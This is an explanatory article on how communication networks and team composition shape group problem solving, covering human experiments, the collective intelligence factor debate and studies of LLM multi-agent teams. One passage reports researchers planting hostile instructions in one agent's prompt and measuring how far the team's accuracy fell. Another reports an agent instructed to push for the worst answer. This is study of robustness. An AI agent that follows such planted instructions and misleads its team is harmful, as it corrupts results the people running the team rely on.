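If everyone sees every result, an early run of bad luck can lead the whole community to stop testing the new treatment, and then no new evidence can correct the mistake. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because people who wrongly prefer the new treatment keep testing it. In a ring, where each researcher hears from only two others, misleading results spread slowly, so somebody is more likely to continue testing. In Zollman's simulations, rings reached the right answer more often than fully connected communities but took much longer.

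People in DeGroot's model only average the opinions they start with. The researchers in Zollman's model also choose what evidence to gather, so agreeing early can lead them to stop gathering it.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the parameters of Zollman's model in their 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* Extra communication made groups less likely to find the better treatment only when the problem was very hard, with few researchers, small trials or two treatments of nearly equal quality. Otherwise, both fully connected and less connected groups were almost always right, and the fully connected ones were faster. Misleading results quickly become rare as the difference between treatments grows.

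| True success rate of the new treatment | Chance that a trial of 1,000 patients has fewer than 500 successes |
| :- | :- |
| 50.1% | 46% |
| 51% | 25% |
| 55% | less than 0.1% |

A research community rarely knows beforehand how hard its problem is, so Zollman's result is a weak reason to tell scientists to talk less. It is a better reason to make sure somebody keeps testing an idea after most people have given up on it.

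### Changing the connections over time

A group can get some of the benefits of both kinds of network by sharing solutions only occasionally. In a 2018 experiment, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Group members saw one another's routes in every round, in every third round, or never. Groups whose members never saw one another's routes produced the best single solutions but had a poor average. Constant contact raised the average but made the best solutions worse. Groups with occasional contact matched the average of groups in constant contact and found the best solutions as often as people working separately.

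People can also choose new contacts as they learn who is reliable. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (2020), Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues had groups estimate the correlation in scatter plots. Some members got much clearer plots than others, and the researchers changed which members got the clearer plots partway through. When people could see how well everyone had done and choose whom to follow, they began to follow the accurate members. The group's average estimate then became more accurate than its best member's.

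As in DeGroot's model, concentrating influence in a few members is risky, but feedback reduces the risk because people can stop relying on a source that becomes less accurate. Groups cannot correct their choice of contacts this way when nobody learns the right answer for years.

### Networks of AI agents

Engineers can decide exactly which AI agents read one another's messages. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this control to track how one agent's answer spread through a team of six GPT-3.5 agents on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and recorded how often the team's answer became wrong too. On 500 questions that the team had got wrong, they gave one agent the right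 answer.

Shen and colleagues started with a fully connected team and removed ties until only a chain was left. By their measure, which gives less weight to well-connected agents, an error had up to 19% less effect in the chain. But a correct answer had about 10% more effect in the fully connected team. Accuracy on the test was highest with a moderate number of ties.

In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared several patterns of connection on general knowledge, two kinds of programming and sentence writing. They placed one agent at each node to do the work and another on each tie to criticise it. The table shows their results beside those from a similar comparison by Shen and colleagues on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The random networks have irregular ties.

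| Average score out of 100 | Shen and colleagues (GPT-4o, six tests) | Qian and colleagues (GPT-3.5, four tests) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent reasoning step by step | 82.8 | 57.6 |
| Chain | 84.5 | 60.8 |
| Tree | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| Fully connected | 82.2 | 63.2 |
| Random | 85.3 | 65.2 |

Random networks did best among these patterns in both studies, but full connection came last in one and second in the other. These rankings are based on averages, and results varied widely between tasks. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the chain was the best pattern for developing whole programs and the tree was the best for writing sentences. On short programming problems, every pattern did worse than a single agent. The chain solved 37% of them, compared with 61% for the single agent.

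The effect of the ties is hard to separate from the effect of extra work. Each tie in Qian and colleagues' system adds another critic and another round of revision, so denser networks use more computing power. How agents talk also matters. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, ordinary debate scored 87.5, more than any pattern in the table, although agents in a debate usually read everyone's answers. Fewer ties may be enough even in debate. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which debates with fewer ties used less computing power and were at least as accurate.

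Sparse patterns have their own weakness, because one compromised agent can lower the whole group's accuracy. When Shen and colleagues put hostile instructions into one agent's prompt, groups connected in simple patterns such as chains and trees lost up to 11.8 points of accuracy. In a chain, information going from one end to the other must pass through every agent in between, so each of them has the kind of control that Cat and Dan had.

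The most direct comparison with people comes from He and colleagues, who had LLM agents play Mason and Watts's game on the same eight networks. Each group had 16 instances of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and played on newly generated maps. Without further instructions, the agents chose the exact centre of the map for 7,677 of their 7,680 first guesses. They gained almost nothing from one another's first results, and which network they played on made no clear difference.

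Adding one sentence that told the agents to choose their first point at random raised the average score by 9.4 points out of 100. Efficient networks then did better, as they had with people, but the gap between the fastest and slowest network was only about 2.3 points. The gap had disappeared by the last round because the agents had all gathered in one place.

| | Agents with the original prompt | Agents told to start at random | People |
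| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Choices close to a contact's previous choice | 77% | 86% | 54% |
| Average distance between members in the last round | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 10 |
| Correlation between a member's copying and score | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The agents copied more than people did but gained less from it. Agents that started at random came within a point of the maximum score in 62% to 76% of games, while a standard search program with the same information did so in at least 91%. He and colleagues tested only one model, and other models may search differently. Still, their results suggest that an operator who runs many copies of a model should first make sure they start in different places.

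Starting separately also helps when there is no best answer to find. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had agents discuss and write proposals for AI research, mostly using the model DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety as an effective number of different proposals, which counts near-duplicates as little more than one. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised this number only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Ideas started out more varied when agents wrote their first thoughts before reading anyone else's. When agents split into subgroups, the variety of their ideas recovered partway through the discussion, and they criticised one another more later in the discussion.

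These methods may not suit every model. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, subgroups produced less variety than the ordinary discussion. Chen and colleagues treat that comparison as illustrative, because the two setups differed in the agents' assigned roles as well as their connections.

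## Whether groups have a general intelligence of their own

Some groups may be better than others at nearly everything, as some people seem to be, even though a network or membership that suits one task can suit another badly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that students who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. He attributed this to a single general ability, now called *g*, which is the main thing IQ tests measure. The *c* factor is a proposed counterpart for groups, and researchers look for it by correlating group scores across different tasks.

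There is good evidence that groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others. It is less clear whether the proposed general factor, *c*, predicts anything that the members' own intelligence does not, and the popular idea that *c* comes from social skill has the least support. Writers often treat these claims as one, but scores could correlate for reasons unrelated to social skill, or even to working as a group.

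### What factor analysis measures

Suppose many groups each do five tasks. Researchers rescale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 5. They then look for the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from group to group. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance.) This weighted sum is called the first component, and its variance divided by 5 is its share of the total variance.

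If every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*, the five weights are equal, at 1/√5 each. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of 5 + 20r, from five variances of 1 and 20 covariances of *r*. Multiplying by the squared weight, 1/5, gives 1 + 4r, so the first component's share is:

(1 + 4r) / 5

With a correlation of 0.28, the share is 2.12 / 5, or about 42%. Unrelated tasks would still give 20%, because each task accounts for a fifth of the total.

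The first component therefore mixes what the tasks have in common with what is specific to each. A stricter method treats each score as a common factor multiplied by a number, called the task's loading, plus a remainder specific to that task. The correlation between two tasks is then the product of their loadings. If all the correlations are 0.28, each loading is √0.28, or about 0.53, and the common factor explains 0.53², or about 28%, of the variance.

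| Correlation between every two of five tasks | Share of the first component | Share of the common factor |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.28 | 42% | 28% |
| 0.55 | 64% | 55% |

Neither method explains why the scores are correlated. If a group's result were the average of what its members could do alone, groups with cleverer members would do better on every task, and a general factor would appear.

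### The 2010 experiments

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies with 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together, then each group played checkers against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with a building design task.

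In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and the first component explained 43% of the variance, compared with 18% for the next. In a sample this small, chance alone can raise the first component's share above 20%, but the threshold that Woolley and colleagues used puts the limit at about 28%. In the second study, the first component explained 44%. The stricter method reduced the two studies' shares to 31% and 35%.

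A group's *c* score correlated with its performance at checkers (0.52) and on the design task (0.28). In the two studies combined, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the smartest member (0.19). Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

Social sensitivity correlated somewhat more strongly with *c*, at 0.26. Woolley and colleagues measured it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words describes each person's state of mind. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower *c* scores (a correlation of −0.41). Groups with more women had higher scores (0.23), largely because the women scored higher on the Eyes test.

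### One factor or several

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. In Woolley's first study, for example, the factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores on the visual puzzles, but only a tenth of the variation in brainstorming.

Credé and Howardson also suspected that low effort had inflated the correlations. Suppose that scores on different tasks are unrelated among groups that try, but one group in ten makes little effort and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. Each task then has a variance of 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 1.36 across all groups, and any two tasks have a covariance of 0.36. The correlation is 0.36 / 1.36, or 0.26, nearly as high as the one in the 2010 study.

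Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support this explanation, but agreed that the measures need improving. It is also debatable whether low effort is an artefact, because a group that puts little effort into five tasks will probably do badly on a sixth, and its *c* score would correctly predict that.

On the weak loadings, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) calculated in *g versus c* that *c* explained an average of 30% of the variance across the tasks in eight samples. Some statisticians recommend at least 50%. But when 85 students took an ordinary IQ test, *g* also explained 30% of the variance in its four parts, so individual intelligence would fail this standard too.

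*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) has the largest body of data, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and *c* accounted for 44% of the variance, so the 2010 result was not a fluke of small samples. However, all 22 studies came from the same team and used its own set of tests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

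In one of those, Barlow and Dennis found no general factor in groups that worked by text chat (*'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, LSE Business Review, 2017). Their first component explained 42% of the variance, about the same as Woolley's. But they used only three tasks, and the first component would explain 33% even if the tasks were unrelated.

In their own experiment, Rowe, Hattie and Munro gave 29 groups of students five tests modelled on the parts of an IQ test. Every correlation between the tests was positive and the first component accounted for 41% of the variance, yet two factors fitted the scores better than one. They interpreted one factor as using existing knowledge and the other as solving new problems. Twenty-nine groups are too few to settle the matter, but the result shows that a large first component does not rule out a second factor.

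The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of earlier experiments in which a single factor appeared only for tasks with a clear method and one right answer. Several factors were needed to explain performance on creative tasks, negotiations and open-ended decisions.

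Woolley's team has since moved closer to its critics' position. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 22 studies and found that a model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning explained the data better than the alternatives they tried, especially in established groups. The model is hierarchical, with the general factor above these three. Its good fit is weak evidence for the general factor, because three factors have only three correlations among them, and a single factor with three loadings can usually reproduce any three positive correlations exactly.

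### Whether *c* adds anything to members' own ability

In both of the 2010 studies, *c* predicted groups' performance on the final task even when Woolley and colleagues controlled for members' average intelligence, which barely predicted it. Rowe, Hattie and Hester found the same pattern when they pooled these two studies with later ones. The correlation with performance on separate tasks was 0.26 for *c* (eight samples) and 0.06 for average IQ (five samples).

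The figure for IQ is suspiciously low. Three earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more kinds of group, found a correlation of about 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance, slightly higher than the figure for *c*. Average IQ also varies less across random groups than IQ does across individuals, which makes its effect harder to detect. For groups of three, the spread is only 58% as large. With 40 groups, as in Woolley's first study, researchers would detect a true correlation of 0.28 only 42% of the time.

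Results also depend on who ran the study. According to Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review, Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the *c* factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. The correlation between *c* and average IQ was 0.10 in their samples and 0.32 in the independent ones.

*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) reported a much stronger link. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.9. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the contrast with the 2010 results. Bates and Gupta used tasks such as word fluency and finding missing letters, which resemble parts of an IQ test more closely than 2010 tasks such as typing a text together or planning a shopping trip.

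A fairer comparison would have people take one version of a test alone and an equivalent version as a group. Blanchard and colleagues did this with a reasoning test for pairs. On tasks with one right answer, they found the members' cognitive ability and confidence mattered about equally.

A high group score does not show that the group gained anything by working together. In an experiment that Rowe and colleagues describe, individuals averaged an IQ of 122 on a test of visual puzzles. When the researchers took the most common answer to each puzzle from 12 people who had never spoken to one another, the result was equivalent to an IQ of 145. To show that *c* belongs to the group, researchers would need to find that it predicts performance better than a combination of the members' separate answers does.

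### Whether social skill is the cause

The best evidence for the role of social sensitivity comes from *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014). The researchers assigned 68 groups of four to work either face to face or by text chat. The correlation between *c* and the group's average score on the Eyes test was 0.53 face to face and 0.55 in the chat groups, whose members never saw each other's eyes. The researchers concluded that the test measures a broad ability to work out what other people are thinking.

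Vocabulary could be a more mundane explanation. Blanchard and colleagues note that the Eyes test partly measures it, because people must choose between words for subtle states of mind. A good vocabulary would also help in a text chat and on many of the group tasks.

Neither Bates and Gupta nor Rowe, Hattie and Munro found a significant link between *c* and social sensitivity or equal turn-taking. These null results don't rule out a link, because a study of 40 groups would detect a correlation of 0.26 only 37% of the time. Blanchard and colleagues found that social sensitivity made a small contribution in pairs, although they had expected none.

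Most of this research is correlational, so it cannot establish causes. Groups may, for example, share the conversation more equally because the work is going well. Riedl and colleagues found that the way a group works together predicts *c* better than its members' skills do, but this does not support equal turns, because one feature of good teamwork in this research is that members contribute in proportion to their ability. In a group of unequal ability, some members should therefore do more than others. Equal turns make more sense in tasks like the hidden profile, where every member has facts that the others need.

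Researchers could test the causal claim by forming groups from people with high or low scores on the Eyes test but similar IQs and vocabularies, or by requiring some groups but not others to take equal turns.

### A general factor in teams of AI agents

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, ran the same kind of test on AI agents. They built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight models, all well behind the current best. The agents in each group debated, each reading some or all of the others' answers. The tasks covered general knowledge, mathematics, chess moves, programming and writing sentences.

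The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, and the first factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 43% in the 2010 study of people. A factor calculated from any four tasks predicted performance on the fifth, with correlations above 0.8 for three of the tasks and around 0.5 for the other two. But chess and writing scores had a correlation of only 0.09, and a standard test rejected an exact fit to a single-factor model, which it had not done in either of Woolley's studies.

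The higher percentage does not mean that AI groups have more collective intelligence than human ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that single models also show a general factor, citing Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. A group of agents running a strong model will tend to beat a group running a weak one on most tasks, whether or not the agents gain from working together. Because the eight models differed so much in ability, correlations between tasks were bound to be high.

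The groups containing only copies of one model show this clearly. The table gives their scores after two rounds, scaled so that the mean across all 108 groups is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

| Model | Three copies | Five copies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GLM-4 9B | 53 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70 | 75 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 74 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 107 | 110 |
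| Qwen2.5 32B | 112 | 114 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 117 | 120 |

Zhou and colleagues also tested each of these groups with three rounds, for a total of 32 groups of copies. The choice of model accounts for 98% of the variation in their scores, and group size and the number of rounds explain very little. For groups of copies, then, the factor is almost entirely a measure of the model.

This fits with how little independent judgement copies of the same model add. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured teams of Qwen2.5 7B agents that debated on three tests. By its formula, such a team is worth at most 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents, however large it grows.

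In mixed groups, the arrangement does matter. Zhou and colleagues connected the same five models in a star, with one in the centre exchanging answers with the other four. The group scored 108 with the strongest model in the centre and as low as 87 with a weaker one. When all five read one another's answers, the group scored 97. Since the members were the same each time, the differences must come from how they worked together.

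Zhou and colleagues conclude that collaboration matters more than the agents' individual ability. They measure collaboration mainly by whether the stronger agents have more connections. This measure is useful for deciding where to place models of unequal ability, but it is meaningless for copies of the same model, which are all equally strong.

To find a *c* factor that belongs to the team, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and vary how the agents work together, for instance through their roles, instructions and connections. If the arrangements that did well at programming also did well at chess and writing, that would be evidence of a general ability to collaborate. Zhou and colleagues tried only four arrangements of copies per model, all fully connected, which is too few to tell. Other results give some reason to doubt that one arrangement would be best at everything. *Multi-agent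 Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which tested 13 models in teams of up to 30 agents, found that LLM teams' performance depends on the type of task.

A positive result would also mean something slightly different for a team of AI copies than for a human group. An operator can recreate the AI team exactly, so its score would describe a design that anyone with the same model could use, whereas a human group's score describes particular people, who may work differently if one of them leaves.

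## When a team does better than its best member

A team can beat its best member when others have knowledge or skills that the best member lacks and the team recognises who is right. Human teams often do this on long tests, where different people get different questions right. AI teams do best on work that splits into separate parts, but many of their reported gains come from the extra computing power that several agents use.

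### Hong and Page's case for varied teams

The boldest theoretical claim is that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) summed it up as "diversity trumps ability" in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In one model of team problem solving, every possible solution has a value, and one solution is the best. Each member starts from some solution and searches for better ones until they get stuck. When one member of a team gets stuck, another continues from the same solution, and the team stops when nobody can find a better one.

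Suppose five designs are arranged in a ring, with values of 20, 60, 40, 80 and 100 in that order. Ana compares her current design with the next one in the ring, moves to it if it is better, and repeats this until the next one is no better. Ben does the same, but looks two places ahead.

| Starting design | Ana alone | Ben alone | Ana and Ben together |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First (20) | 60 | 100 | 100 |
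| Second (60) | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Third (40) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fourth (80) | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Fifth (100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 84 | 92 | 100 |

Ben is the better searcher. Two people who searched like Ben would still average 92, because they would both get stuck on the design worth 80. Ana sometimes gets stuck on the design worth 60, but she can always move on from the one worth 80.

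Hong and Page's theorem concerns teams drawn from a pool, where a team may contain many copies of the same member. It assumes that no member ever makes a solution worse and that a second copy of a member adds nothing. It also assumes that every member sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, but that for every solution except the best, some member of the pool can improve it. Finally, it assumes that one member does better on average than any other. Under these assumptions, a large enough random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team made up of the top performers from a much larger random draw.

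### Whether the assumptions contain the result

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. (She also found a counterexample to the published version, which she repaired by assuming that no two solutions have the same value.)

Her illustration has a pool of six members, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws of the die pick a random team of 50, which includes all six members about 99.9% of the time. A team with all six always finds the best solution, because the theorem assumes that one of them can improve on any other solution. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 performers produces a team made up entirely of copies of the top member, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random team does better because it includes all six members, including the top one.

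Page applied the theorem to an employer hiring 200 people from thousands of applicants. Thompson replies that it would apply only if the employer could clone them.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, in which the theorem's assumptions generally did not hold. Members searched a ring of 2,000 solutions with random values. Each tried three different step sizes between 1 and 20 in a fixed order, which allows 6,840 different members. A team of ten randomly chosen members did better than a team of the ten best individuals. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible, they did worse than the typical random team.

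Thompson's test is limited by its measure of diversity, which she took from Hong and Page. It compares two members' step sizes position by position, so a member with steps of 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2, even though both get stuck at exactly the same solutions and so can't help each other. Thompson's data also give some support to Hong and Page's explanation that top performers tend to be alike, since three of her ten best members used the steps 6, 10 and 17 in some order.

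The random values are a more serious problem. They make a solution's value useless as a guide to its neighbours, so a member who searches well on one set of values has no real skill to apply to another. In later simulations where neighbouring solutions had similar values, teams of the best performers won. Varied teams did better again when members had a wider range of search methods to draw on. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from a replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

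A relay is not always the best way to use a team, even when its members complement one another. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared relays with groups whose members worked separately and then submitted the best of their solutions. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. Hong and Page's model also differs from many real teams in that everyone can see how good each solution is, while real teams often have to argue about it.

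### How often human teams beat their best member

In 1989 Larry Michaelsen and two colleagues reported that 215 of 222 student teams had outscored their best member. The students took multiple-choice and true-or-false tests alone, then immediately retook them as a team, and both scores counted towards their course grade.

Scott Tindale and James Larson objected in 1992 that total scores don't show what happens on each question. Suppose that on a ten-question test, Ana gets questions 1 to 7 right, Ben gets 1 to 5 and 8, and Cat gets 1 to 5 and 9. If their team gets 1 to 8 right, it beats Ana, its best member, by one. But it got no question right that all three had missed, and it missed question 9, which Cat had right. Tindale and Larson went through Michaelsen's results question by question and found that the teams never did as well as they would have if one correct member had always convinced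 the rest.

Total scores are the right comparison for deciding whether to rely on a team or on its best member, and on these tests the team nearly always scored higher. The question-by-question comparison helps explain why. It suggests that the teams won because members filled gaps in one another's knowledge, not because discussion produced new answers.

Teams do less well in other studies. In the second experiment in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, 79 groups scored on average 9.8 points higher than their average member but only matched their best member.

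The complexity of the task may explain some of the variation. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues had people assign students to rooms, either alone or in groups of three that communicated by text chat. Participants earned points for each assignment and lost 100 for each rule they broke. More students, rooms and rules made the task more complex. On complex versions, but not on simple ones, groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individual, taking both time and quality into account. According to MIT Sloan, Almaatouq advises managers who need a workable solution quickly to give complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working separately.

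*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with the same kind of task. Working together raised scores on simple versions and lowered them on complex ones. The study had only seven groups at each level of complexity, and its groups could talk, whereas Almaatouq's could only type. It is therefore weak evidence against Almaatouq's result, but it suggests that complexity alone is not a reliable guide to whether working together helps.

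### Giving AI teams and single agents the same budget

Five AI agents use more computing power than one, so a fair comparison has to give the single agent a similar amount. Suppose five agents debate a question for two rounds, which takes ten calls to the model. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, making 20 answers to read in total. If the question and an answer are equally long, this reading uses as much computing power as ten more calls. The whole debate therefore uses as much as asking one agent the question 20 times.

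Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a general formula for *K* agents that debate for *T* rounds:

equivalent number of separate answers = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, which is one half in the example.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also checked the comparisons in nine published studies. In 123 cases, a team had beaten one answer from a single agent. In 53 of those cases, the team's lead disappeared when it was compared with a set of separate attempts combined by a method such as voting. Eight of the studies compared teams with repeated attempts or with a matched budget, and in all eight the teams did worse on average.

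Tests by Choi and colleagues show that debate can seem to help even when it lowers accuracy. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote on the five agents' first answers, given before any of them had read the others', was right 74.7% of the time. By Fan and colleagues' measure, the collaboration gain was at most 71.5 / 74.7, or 0.96, because the vote used less computing power than the debate.

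A team that does worse than its best member despite having a bigger budget has clearly failed to gain from teamwork, but if it does better, the extra budget may be the reason.

### Which tasks AI teams gain and lose on

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their results without checking them. The others had an orchestrator, discussion among the agents, or both. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The table shows average success rates.

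| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study the news about a merger while a second read official filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and covered less.

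The Minecraft tasks involve crafting objects, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. But the recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

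Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, but the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. The teams' losses in planning are convincing because they occurred despite this advantage. The gain in financial analysis is large and easy to explain, so teamwork probably accounts for some of it, but the experiment does not show how much.

They also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, since there is less left to gain. This is only a rough guide, because on the office tasks the best kind of team slightly outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. Their full statistical model, which also accounts for features such as the number of tools, correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back for testing.

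### When splitting a long task pays

Splitting up a task can help even when every agent runs the same model, because each one starts with an empty context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain this with an agent that checks a ledger and becomes more likely to make a mistake as its context fills. In their illustrative figures, the chance is about 1% on the first entry, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th.

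A team can hand the ledger to a new agent after every five entries. But each agent must summarise its work for the next, and each summary has a 2% chance of losing something essential. On these figures, the chances of checking the whole ledger without a mistake are as follows.

| Entries | One agent | A new agent every five entries |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
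| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

If a summary lost something essential 5% of the time, the single agent would be slightly ahead at ten entries. If a full context did no harm, splitting the ledger would only add risk. Some theorists have proved that a single agent with the same information and budget always does at least as well as a team. According to Anchan and Sen, those proofs assume that an agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one.

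Anchan and Sen then ran a real test with one model. They first measured how errors grew with context and how much information was lost at each handover. From this they predicted that splitting the work would start to help at about ten entries. It helped at 20, 50 and 100 entries, the only lengths they tried, and the teams' success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. A single agent might get the same benefit by summarising its own notes and clearing its context, with the same risk of losing information.

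### Why AI teams waste their experts

A team of different models has members with different strengths, as Hong and Page recommend. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave a team of four models 100 questions from each of five tests. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted.

| Test | Team | Team that knew who the expert was | Best single model | At least one model right |
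| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell up to 41.1% short of their best member. That figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the team scored 28% and the "best member", meaning whichever model happened to be right on each question, scored 47.5%. Tindale and Larson applied the same standard to student teams. The AI teams scored within two points of the best single model on four tests and about ten points below it on mathematics. An operator would still have done better to use that model alone, since it cost less.

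When Pappu and colleagues told teams which model was the expert on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. However, the researchers had chosen each expert by checking which model was right, and an operator cannot do that in advance.

Knowing which agent was the expert did not always help much. In an exercise often used with human teams, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's reasoning about each item. Even when the instructions named the expert and urged the others to defer to it, the team's errors were 82% larger than the expert's. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use on the sunlit side of the Moon. Another agent called the expert's points valid but proposed ranking the heater somewhat higher as a compromise.

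Teams that compromised more did worse on this exercise, and larger teams fell further behind their expert. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human teams usually matched their expert once they knew who it was. They suspect that AI agents compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they did not test this. Compromising also limited the harm from a bad member: when one agent had instructions to push for the worst possible ranking, the team's result hardly changed. These Moon exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and old, so newer models may be better at judging when to defer.

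### Two experiments with large teams

In August 2026, Anthropic described two experiments with larger teams and newer models. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to particular parts of the code and had them work without communicating.

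With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about one per 100,000 tokens. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about one per 310,000. But the separate agents had to focus on each project's core code, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere and found about half of their flaws outside the core. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

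The experiment therefore does not show that communication made the search more efficient. To test that, Anthropic would need separate agents that were also free to search anywhere. The team did work differently, since its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. It also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both methods.

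An agent that misses a flaw does not hinder another agent's search. In the second experiment, the agents depended much more on one another's work. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. All the games were bad, whichever model the agents ran. It also made little difference whether Anthropic let the agents form their own teams, specified the types of team, or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

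Anthropic measured how well the agents coordinated by how many of their proposed changes ended up in the shared code and by how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

| Models | Proposed changes | Sharing of files |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few accepted, because they often conflicted | Some |
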